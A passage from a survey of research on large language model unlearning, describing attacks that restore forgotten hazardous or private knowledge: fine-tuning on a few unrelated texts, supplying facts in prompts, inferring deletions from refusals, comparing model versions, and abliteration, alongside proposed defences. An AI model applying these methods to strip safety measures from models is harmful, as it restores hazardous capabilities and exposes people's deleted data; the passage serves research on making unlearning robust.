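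In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, then trained it to forget the series by teaching it alternative continuations of the same text. The attacker's passages did not contain the words "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before the attack and "Hermione Granger" after it.

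Both attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time if the developer had stopped unlearning early. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, but with gradient ascent it also damages the model more. On TOFU, the success rate dropped when the attacker trained for more than 40 steps.

### Public text on the same subject

An attacker who has none of the forget set can often find harmless text about the same things. Hu and colleagues tested this on hazardous knowledge by unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They picked 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from public articles related to each. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 scored each reply from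 1 to 10.

The table shows Zephyr's average scores when the developer did the unlearning by training a small set of add-on weights. The original model scored 5.92.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Changing all the weights gave no better protection. With gradient ascent, the average then rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after the attack.

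These scores probably overstate how much biology knowledge the models recovered. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was a good and relevant answer, but nobody checked in a laboratory whether it was true. The unlearned models had been writing near-gibberish, so the scores may have risen partly just because the models could write coherent sentences about viruses again.

When a model had been unlearned with RMU, relearning easily restored its answers to multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material. The attack worked much better if the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

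They then tried to recover exact wording. They made Llama-2-7B-chat memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then unlearned it. The attacker trained the model only on GPT-4-written general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that shared no text with the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model produced much more of the original second half than before the attack, especially if the developer had used gradient ascent or NPO to unlearn the excerpt.

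Exact wording may be unusually easy to restore. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had unlearned Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Relearning on samples from the forget set restored the wording more than it restored knowledge of the content. This gives publishers reason to worry if a developer releases the weights.

### Ten ordinary texts

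Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, showed that the attacker's training text hardly needs to be about the forgotten subject. They attacked Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and versions they trained themselves with NPO and with DPO, a standard way of training a model to refuse. The attacker had access to the model's weights and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 5 to 1,000 texts.

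The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Method | Before the attack | After 10 retain-set texts | After 5 forget-set texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

Training on a thousand retain-set texts fully restored the hazardous knowledge, whichever of the three methods had been used to suppress it. Training on just ten reversed nearly all of RMU's effect and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than two percentage points. RMU withstood this attack less well than ordinary refusal training did.

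Łucki and colleagues call the ten texts unrelated, which is slightly too strong, since a retain set for biology can include general biology. But hazardous texts worked hardly any better against RMU than harmless ones, so their content can't have mattered much. Fan, Jia and colleagues also attacked NPO with 60 examples of news stories, school mathematics problems or film reviews, which have nothing to do with pathogens.

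None of this data could have taught a model the answers to expert questions about viruses, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Because training on such data can restore that knowledge, people can also undo unlearning by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded unlearned model to summarize medical notes may restore its hazardous knowledge of virology without noticing.

### Why so little data is enough

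Fan, Jia and colleagues explain relearning by the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. The unlearning loss is low where the model has forgotten. Ordinary unlearning stops in a narrow, steep-sided minimum, so a small change to the weights in the wrong direction can undo the forgetting. If a developer could find a wide, flat minimum instead, an attacker would have to change the weights more to undo it.

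They look for one with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize. Let $\mathcal{L}_U$ be an unlearning loss such as NPO's, $\delta$ a change that an attacker makes to the weights, and $\rho$ the largest change the developer prepares for. The training solves

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_U(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right],$$

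where $\lambda$ weights the retain set. For small $\rho$, the worst case is close to

$$\mathcal{L}_U(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_U(\theta)\rVert,$$

so the method amounts to a penalty on steep slopes. In practice, the training software moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that most weakens the unlearning, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the weights it started from.

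The next table shows accuracy on the biology questions after attacks with texts from the forget set, again on Zephyr-7B.

| Attacker's training | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 texts, once | 43 | 30 |
| 20 texts, three times | 63 | 41 |
| 40 texts, once | 61 | 50 |
| 60 texts, once | 63 | 55 |

SAM clearly slowed the attack, but training on 60 texts still restored about three-quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing. Both unlearned models were also badly damaged. They scored 44% and 42% on MMLU, compared with 58% for the original Zephyr in Li and colleagues' tests.

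In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) look at the model's activations instead. Across many forget texts, activations vary a lot along a few directions, which they call the dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, the minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and barely changed the minor ones. Relearning then reversed the changes to the dominant components, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the changes to the minor ones.

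They derive an approximate rule for this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$ and the attacker trains for $T$ steps, then

$$\text{share of the change reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, only about 2% has gone along the second. The rule relies on a linear approximation to training, and it assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

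If this is right, developers should unlearn along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues built a method for this, MCU, which removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values. It can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient rather than the loss. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's attack, retraining on four-fifths of the questions and testing on the rest. The table shows accuracy after the attack.

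| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

MCU alone achieved little except on the years. CIR produced the large improvement, and MCU then added a few points. Combining them kept the attacker's accuracy not far above guessing and lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point or less. That is a very good result for unlearning after pretraining, though it was reported by the method's own developers.

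A further test supports the explanation more directly. On cybersecurity, Xiao and colleagues removed either the 32 most dominant directions, 32 from the next group down, or 32 random ones. The attacker reached 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, compared with 37.2% for CIR without any of these removals. Only removing the dominant directions made a real difference, though only of 5.6 points.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the form of the attacker's sentences matters more than their subject. Earlier work on the BLUR benchmark had concluded that text closer in subject to the forgotten material restores more of it. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's sets of related text differed in size, so the attacker had trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result along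 the way, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as text about Harry.

They then used TOFU to test whether relearning depends on the form of the training questions or on their subject. The model had to forget ten authors, and the attacker wanted their full names. One attacker trained on other questions about the same people, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" Another trained on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same people recovered none of the names, even though the questions contained those names. Training on questions about other authors' names recovered the forgotten names within a few steps.

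Yoon and colleagues traced this to the form of the answers in TOFU, which consist of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Because the phrase recurs across answers, unlearning lowered its probability more than the name's. An attacker who restores the phrase by training on it with anyone's name also recovers the forgotten name.

Their remedy is to rewrite the forget questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the same attack recovered no names, and the model also kept more of what it knew about other authors. But the attacker used the original question form, and one who also varied the form might do better.

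### Comparing the explanations

A steep-sided dip in the loss can explain how far the weights must move to restore the knowledge, but not which training data will move them that far. It can't alone explain why training on questions about strangers' names restores the knowledge when training on questions about the right person doesn't.

Sentence form explains the TOFU result well, but TOFU's questions and answers are unusually repetitive. It explains much less about the attack on RMU, in which Łucki and colleagues trained on ordinary texts and tested on multiple-choice questions. The dominant-components explanation fits that result better, because RMU makes one large change to the activations on all forget texts, pushing them toward the same point. Łucki and colleagues measured the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, and removed that direction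 while the model was running. This raised accuracy to 64.7%, the same as before unlearning, without any training. Training on the attacker's ten texts presumably weakened the same change.

Form and dominant components may also be partly the same thing. Yoon and colleagues found that the forgotten questions' activations and gradients were much closer to those of questions with the same form than to those of questions on the same subject. If sentence form accounts for much of the variation along the dominant components, training on the forgotten questions' form would reverse changes along those components. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to check.

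A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the subject of the training text still matters somewhat. They had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of first names that repeatedly included "Anthony Mark", and then unlearned the lists. Training on English text that ended with "Anthony" brought back "Mark" in every test. Japanese text ending with "Anthony" did so in 9% of tests, no better than gibberish, and English women's names without "Anthony" did so in 20%.

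Relearning also succeeded much more often when the original association was stronger. When "Anthony Mark" had appeared seven times in the memorized data, 17 steps of relearning recovered it in every test. The recovery rate was 23% with three appearances and zero with one. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' finding that unlearning works better on rare facts.

### When the developer hosts the fine-tuning

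An attacker can carry out relearning through a hosted fine-tuning service, without having the model's weights. Hu and colleagues therefore include customers of these services among the attackers they consider, and Barez and colleagues warn that relearning threatens proprietary models for the same reason.

Screening the training file is a weak defence. A filter might catch a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, but it would be unlikely to reject ten ordinary articles or a list of questions about other people's names. Yoon and colleagues point out that a service that refused such files would also turn away many honest customers.

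The developer can instead unlearn again after the customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues suggested when they introduced RMU. One of them later said in an online discussion that the paper mainly had this attacker in mind. Łucki and colleagues' result therefore contradicts the paper less than it seems to, since their attacker could change the weights after the developer had finished unlearning.

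Unlearning protects better when the developer, not the attacker, is the last to change the weights. If a customer fine-tunes an unlearned model, the fine-tuning may undo the unlearning. The developer can unlearn the customer's copy again before serving it. The customer can then only send prompts to the result, and RMU resists most prompts fairly well. The developer must repeat this every time the customer fine-tunes. This defence is not available once the weights are public, because the attacker can always make the last change.

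Repeated unlearning has drawbacks even on a hosted service. Every customized copy needs its own unlearning run and a check that it worked. RMU also removes a lot of harmless virology knowledge, so a vaccine company might pay to train a model on its own research and receive one that has lost much of that knowledge.

The last unlearning run may sometimes fail. The RMU author said that the paper had tested only probes and an automated prompt search. A stronger test would let the attacker fine-tune the model before the developer's unlearning, using data chosen so that its effects survive. For example, a customer might teach the model hazardous material that the forget set doesn't include, or teach it to give the same answers in an unusual format.

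### Defences under other people's tests

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs unlearning that survives an attacker's fine-tuning. SAM has had two outside tests, and neither was very encouraging. Xiao and colleagues found that it reduced recovery slightly and inconsistently, and often weakened the model's other abilities.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the other test in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. The attacker fine-tuned Zephyr on hazardous texts that the developer had not used for unlearning. After 125 updates, accuracy on the biology questions was 36.4% with NPO alone and 38.5% with NPO and SAM. On cybersecurity it was 31.1% and 35.6%, so adding SAM slightly weakened the protection in both subjects. Unlike Fan, Jia and colleagues' experiment, this one required every model to keep at least 95% of its general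 ability, so SAM's benefit may depend on unlearning hard enough to damage the model.

Tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Łucki and colleagues report that TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others. In another online discussion, a researcher said that it fails when the attacker trains a small set of add-on weights, a common way to fine-tune large models. The researcher expected that developers could fix this by including such attacks in the training. They would still have to anticipate the next variation, and Barez and colleagues note that defences of this kind tend to be expensive, unstable and harmful to ordinary performance.

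*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes LOCUS, an unlearning method that changes as little of the model as possible. It swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts to find which parts of the model produce hazardous answers. Within those parts, it removes the directions that distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones, except where they overlap with directions the model needs for other tasks. A final round of gradient training then weakens what is left.

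In tests by its developers, Das and Roy, LOCUS cut Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general ability. More than a third of the model's advantage over guessing remained before any attack. Das and Roy then further trained several unlearned models that all started at about 40% accuracy. Every model recovered, though LOCUS's did so more slowly than the others, and they describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

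Li, Wang and colleagues propose gradient sealing, which is instead meant to stop a model from learning something it doesn't yet know. For example, a company might want to release a model that nobody can easily train on certain people's private details, which the model has never seen.

Ordinary unlearning does little to prevent relearning. An answer's low probability is a poor guide to how quickly training can raise it. Li, Wang and colleagues took a model that had never seen 20 of TOFU's authors and applied NPO or RMU to a few facts about them. The model still learned other facts about those authors when an attacker fine-tuned it.

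Gradient sealing therefore shrinks the gradient that the attacker's training depends on. Many units in a language model's feed-forward layers pass their input $u$ through a function that is almost flat when $u$ is very negative. The gradient through such a unit is proportional to the function's slope at $u$. If the developer can keep $u$ far below zero on hazardous text, the slope is close to zero and the attacker's training barely changes the unit.

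To choose the units, the developer trains a disposable copy of the model on sample data from the forbidden subject and notes which inputs rise. Training then restarts from the original weights and adds a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\right],$$

which is zero once a chosen unit's input falls below the negative threshold $\tau$. Other terms in the loss lower the probability of forbidden answers and preserve the model's other abilities.

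The results depend heavily on the size of the model and on whether the developer has the attacker's data. The table shows extraction strength, as a percentage, after an attacker has made five training passes through the TOFU data. Extraction strength is high when the model needs only a little of an answer to complete the rest.

| Model and defence | Attacker has different data from the developer | Attacker has the same data |
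|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO with SAM | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gradient sealing | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, none | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, NPO with SAM | 93.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, gradient sealing | 92.9 | 45.1 |

On the largest model, neither defence slowed an attacker who trained on different questions about the same authors. This is the realistic case, because a developer can't know in advance what an attacker will train on. Li, Wang and colleagues' own analysis may explain part of the failure. When they blocked all updates through the 10% of units most involved in learning the facts, a small model's learning fell by only 24%, so most of the learning must have happened elsewhere in the model.

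### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers of such defences often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other researchers, the best resistance that Casper and colleagues know of lasts only several hundred steps, and fine-tuning undoes most unlearning within dozens of steps. Models that resist for longer tend to lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency. The outside tests the paper cites predate LOCUS and gradient sealing.

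Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. Each training step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, so a defence that lasts "thousands of examples" and one that lasts "hundreds of steps" may be equally strong. Casper and colleagues list the lack of a common measure as one of the field's problems, since papers variously count tokens, steps, computing power or effort.

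The rest of the gap comes mostly from the choice of attack. Developers train their defences against a narrow range of attacks and often test them on similar ones, while outsiders look for attacks the developers left out. Small choices greatly affect the result, such as the size of each training step and whether the attacker trains all the weights or only a few added ones.

Results for RMU show how much a defence's measured strength can depend on the attacker's training method. In the gradient-sealing experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues trained an RMU version of Zephyr on 2,000 examples from hazardous biology texts (125 steps of 16), and its accuracy was still only 34.8%. Łucki and colleagues had already restored an RMU version of the same model to 61.6% with ten harmless examples. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups used different RMU models, but their attacks also differed.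 Li, Wang and colleagues updated all the weights in very small steps, while Łucki and colleagues trained add-on weights, which Yoon and colleagues found recover forgotten knowledge faster. The attack by Li, Wang and colleagues was too weak to distinguish a strong defence from a weak one.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a defence did withstand thousands of training steps, overcoming it may take only minutes and tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether needing suitable training data would be a bigger obstacle. It evidently isn't for RMU, because the attacker can use almost any text.

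## Attackers who know part of the forgotten data or hold an earlier version

A relearning attacker must be able to train the unlearned model. An attacker who can't may still have something the developer didn't plan for, such as a few true facts about the forgotten person or a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

### Reminding a model of what it knew

In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few related facts could bring back forgotten ones, using 40 TOFU questions about authors the model had to forget. In one version of the attack, the prompt gave two other questions about the same author, with their correct answers, before the real question. In the other, the user told the model two true facts about the author, the researchers inserted a reply thanking the user, and the user then asked the question.

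The table shows how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column counts only exact four-word sequences. ULD and EASE (Cong and colleagues' own method) correct the original model's token scores while it runs, without changing its weights.

| Model | Overlap after two solved examples | Overlap after one exchange | Exact sequences after one exchange |
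|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.529 | 0.244 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.411 | 0.429 | 0.120 |
| Gradient difference | 0.439 | 0.428 | 0.135 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 | 0.020 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.248 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.007 |

After one exchange, the SimNPO model revealed as much as the original model. Cong and colleagues conclude that the exchange undid the unlearning, but SimNPO may have removed little to begin with. They also wrote 232 questions, each about one forgotten author and one author the model should remember, with no reminders. The overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.374 for the original model, 0.365 for SimNPO and 0.282 for the retrained model, so SimNPO had closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original and retrained models.

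The retrained model, which was never trained on the authors, gives a baseline for the other scores. Its replies still scored 0.429 because plausible answers to the same question share many words. Gradient difference scored 0.428, so this test gives no sign that the exchange recovered anything from it. NPO scored well below the baseline. This doesn't show more thorough forgetting, because the retrained model had nothing about the authors to forget. NPO's answers were probably worse or further off the subject.

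Such reminders work only if the weights still contain the knowledge, as they did in WMDP++, where solved examples brought back some of the hazardous knowledge that ELM had suppressed.

### Supplying what the model lost

Even complete removal doesn't stop a user who puts the missing knowledge itself into the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this makes unlearning insufficient for controlling what a capable model can do. Language models can learn from their prompts, and unlearning leaves that ability in place. If $M$ is the original model and $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, the attacker needs only some context $c$ such that

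$$\hat{M}(c, x) \approx M(x)$$

for the forbidden questions $x$.

The paper gives an example with animals. A model learns features such as ears, eyes, tails, stripes, being big and galloping. From these it builds the concepts of a cat, a tiger (a big, striped cat) and a zebra (big, striped and galloping). Even if a developer removes the tiger concept perfectly, the model must keep "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about it again. Similarly, a model that was never trained on the word "bomb" may still have learned enough chemistry to help someone who describes one under another name.

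Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because a retrained model can also use a definition in its prompt. The developer could remove the concepts the definition relies on, but the model would then lose its knowledge of zebras.

*UnUnlearning* supports its argument with illustrations but no experiment. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant test in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, although they wanted unlearned models to be able to use information in the prompt. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, then asked questions with the correct answer included in the prompt. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 1. Models unlearned with NPO mostly used the supplied answer, scoring 0.81 and 0.84. Models unlearned with RMU scored 0.00 and 0.05, and in one example the reply was "den" over and over.

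For private or copyrighted material, Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect. A customer who has asked a company to delete their records may still want to paste those records into a chat and ask about them. Their remedy adds a third term to the unlearning loss,

$$\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is a question about forgotten material, $c$ is text containing the answer, and $\lambda_c$ sets the term's weight. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the term keeps the unlearned model close to the original whenever the answer is in the prompt. With it, the RMU models scored 0.99 and 0.97, and they still scored only 0.01 when the prompt left the answer out. NPO paid a small price, since its scores without the answer rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14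 to 0.20 on Qwen.

A developer worried about pathogens would want the opposite, and should presumably leave this term out. For that developer, RMU's gibberish looks like a defence against the attack in *UnUnlearning*, but it may be easy to evade. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, RMU reacted to a particular word, so a description that avoids the usual names might not trigger the gibberish. Peng and colleagues paraphrased the supplied text and placed it in longer passages, but they didn't try disguising its subject.

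Even if Shumailov and colleagues are right, unlearning can still protect an answer from people who don't have it. Someone looking for a stranger's home address can't put it in the prompt, because they don't know it. Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument, and this seems the best reason to do so.

For hazardous biology, unlearning forces an attacker to find the right published papers instead of asking the model. This is a real obstacle for a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but a small one for a trained biologist. The obstacle also shrinks as models get better at reasoning, because the user has to supply less information. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain the parts they don't understand. Another user might lack a single detail, such as one chemical reaction, that is harmless by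 itself. Unlearning the recipe wouldn't prevent the model from helping either user.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that check prompts and replies. An attacker can get around these by splitting a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless. Unlearning could make attacks easier to detect, because an attacker who has to paste in a passage of expert virology is more conspicuous than one who asks a short question, although vaccine researchers paste in such passages too. Filters don't help once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

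### Refusals that give away the subject

Many unlearning methods teach a model to say that it doesn't know. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) showed that these replies can reveal what the developer deleted, even if the model never gives the deleted answer.

An assistant's refusal can reveal a secret when the question already contains it. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers routine questions about every patient but responds that it has no information when asked about one patient's HIV treatment. That response suggests that a record of the treatment was deleted. A law firm's assistant could similarly expose a planned takeover by refusing to discuss two particular companies together.

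Au and colleagues gave their attacker black-box access without token probabilities. The attacker had no copy of the original model and none of the forget set, but did have questions from the retain set, from which it took a list of names and typical question forms. The list included the forgotten name because the researchers assumed that the model would still know some harmless facts about the same person or company. The attacker combined names with question forms, looked for combinations that the model refused unusually often, and repeatedly retested the most suspicious ones. After settling on a name, the attacker tried the question forms with it and kept the questions that the model refused.

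The experiments covered three unlearning methods, three models and three benchmarks of invented facts. Besides TOFU, the benchmarks were DUSK, in which the forget and retain sets overlap, and PISTOL, which asks about relationships between pairs of companies. The attack identified the forgotten name or company pair every time. The table shows how well it then reconstructed the questions.

| Benchmark | Forgotten questions recovered (recall) | Share of reconstructions that were correct (precision) | Queries used |
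|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 86% | 68% | 500 |
| PISTOL | 95% | 66% | 1,000 |
| TOFU | 87% | 58% | 5,000 |

A forgotten question counted as "recovered" if a language model judged that a reconstruction concerned the same person and general topic. This standard is loose enough that a question about someone's date of birth would match one about whether records of the birth exist. The perfect identification score rests on only three targets, because the researchers used the same forgotten person or pair in every run on a given benchmark. When they deleted two people at once, the attack still ranked both above everyone else but sometimes got the number of deleted people wrong. It recovered 59% of the questions about one pair of TOFU authors.

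An attacker who wants to know whether a patient has HIV needs to know which refusals are meaningful, so precision matters more than Au and colleagues suggest when they treat a false positive as a minor problem. With DPO on TOFU, the attack recovered every forgotten question, but only 43% of its reconstructions were correct. That could happen if the model refused almost everything about the author, in which case the refusals would expose the person but not the particular facts. LUNAR, which moves a model's activations toward those it has for things it really doesn't know, produced more selective refusals. Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack on LUNAR recovered a smaller share of the forgotten questions, 78%, but 80% of its reconstructions were correct.

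Standard tests of forgetting don't detect this problem. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack still recovered 96% of the questions. NPO's loss doesn't train models to refuse, but they evidently produced enough replies resembling refusals for the attack to work. Au and colleagues didn't test RMU, whose gibberish would probably be at least as easy to spot. JensUn++, which did well against reworded questions, relies on refusals and may have the same weakness.

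Refusing more broadly is an unattractive defence. On PISTOL, the models also refused questions about neighbouring relationships. An attacker who tried every combination once was sometimes confused by this and found the right pair in 89% of runs, but repeated queries still distinguished the deleted pair from its neighbours. Varying the wording of the refusals is also unlikely to help much, because the attack uses their meaning and combines evidence from many replies.

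Au and colleagues say that an outsider should be unable to tell forgotten questions from ordinary ones. A retrained model might come closer to this, but often by inventing an answer. When Cong and colleagues asked a retrained model to name a forgotten author, it confidently gave a different name. An invented answer is harmless in TOFU, but a hospital can't let its assistant invent a diagnosis for a real patient. Bogen and colleagues point out that a false inference about someone's health may still violate their privacy.

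This kind of leak does much less damage when the forgotten subject is hazardous biology, because a company that unlearns virology will probably announce it. As an exception, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a malicious user could infer from a model's refusal to discuss a particular chemical recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing.

### Comparing the model before and after

An unlearned model may also reveal more to someone who kept the old version. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that this is true even when the developer retrains the model without the deleted data, which is supposed to be the safest form of unlearning.

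The retrained model contains nothing from the deleted records. But the two versions learned from the same data apart from those records, so the differences between their predictions point to what the records said. Wu, Pang and colleagues describe the old version as a blend. If $q$ is the probability of the next word according to the deleted text, then roughly

$$p_{\text{old}} \propto p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; q^{\,\lambda},$$

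where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger if the old model trained longer on the deleted text. Someone who has both versions can estimate $q$.

For example, suppose someone gives both versions the start of a patient's record. The old version gives "asthma" a 30% chance of coming next and "psoriasis" 20%. The new version still gives asthma 30% but gives psoriasis only 2%. With the old version alone, the best guess is asthma. But the deletion made psoriasis much less likely and didn't change asthma, so the deleted record probably said psoriasis.

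Wu, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned each of two small models on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted passage, usually the first half, or the question for TOFU. For a set of synthetic patient records, the attacker might know only details such as a name, a date of birth and the date of a visit. The table gives the percentage of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

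| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| BBC news | Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Patient records | – | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

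Retraining worked well against attackers who had only the new version. Most of the risk usually came from the old version, from which an attacker could extract 14% of the patient records without comparing the two. But deletion increased the risk to the patients whose records the attacker wanted, because comparing the versions raised that figure to 21%. The increase was largest when the old model had memorized the text only moderately well, as is usual when developers avoid overtraining.

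Hiding the difference between versions was hard. When Wu, Pang and colleagues added unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, the attack became only slightly less successful. Adding enough random noise to the training updates removed most of the attacker's advantage, but the model then did barely better on the remaining data than one that had never trained on it. Processing many deletion requests together probably wouldn't do much to hide one person's deletion either, since the size of the forget set made little difference to the attack.

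The developer's best protection is to control access to the old version. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't get those copies back, and publishing a corrected version lets their owners compare the two. On a hosted service, the attacker needs token probabilities from both versions, so they must have saved the old version's probabilities for the right passage before the deletion. A service that returns only text would block this particular attack. Gradient-based unlearning probably exposes the forgotten text to a similar comparison, because it directly lowers that text's probability.

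The experiments provide little evidence about hazardous knowledge, because the biology papers came from WMDP's retain texts, which cover general biology, and the attacker was trying to recover exact sentences. Someone who wants help with a pathogen would rarely have reason to compare versions, because anyone who kept the old weights can ask the old model.

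## Facts and programming skill in open-weight models

If a developer unlearns dangerous knowledge before first publishing a model's weights, outsiders never get an earlier version to question or compare. But the unlearning then has to survive whatever people do to their downloaded copies. In November 2026, Proud and Fram of Reflection AI tested whether any existing method was good enough for this. Reflection faces such decisions itself. According to Turing Post, it published the weights of its own model, Beam, on 16 October.

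### What a release would require

In Proud and Fram's scenario, a developer has finished training a model when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. The developer needs an edit that removes the capability, keeps it from coming back under attack, and leaves neighbouring skills intact. If $\theta$ stands for the edited weights, this means

$$\Delta U(\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau.$$

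Here $\Delta U$ is the loss of useful ability, and $M_f$ is the model's performance on the unwanted task when someone asks in format $f$. The symbol $a$ is an attack the attacker can afford, and "cast" is the rounding that happens when people save or run a model at lower precision. The developer sets the limits $\epsilon$ and $\tau$. The second condition fails if even one format or affordable attack brings the capability back. It doesn't require recovery to be impossible, because an attacker with enough money could always train a new model.

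Besides fine-tuning, the attacker can use abliteration, which edits the weights to delete the internal direction that makes a model refuse.

Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins to avoid training models on hazardous material. Their stand-ins for facts were 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, and invented facts about film directors. Their stand-in for skill was the programming language Perl. A computer can check a Perl program by running it, and Perl is closely related to other languages that the model should still be able to use. They allowed success in two of these, Python and Bash, to fall by less than 10 percentage points each, and the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05. The models were public and had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models or to real laboratory work.

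### Recognizing an answer and producing it

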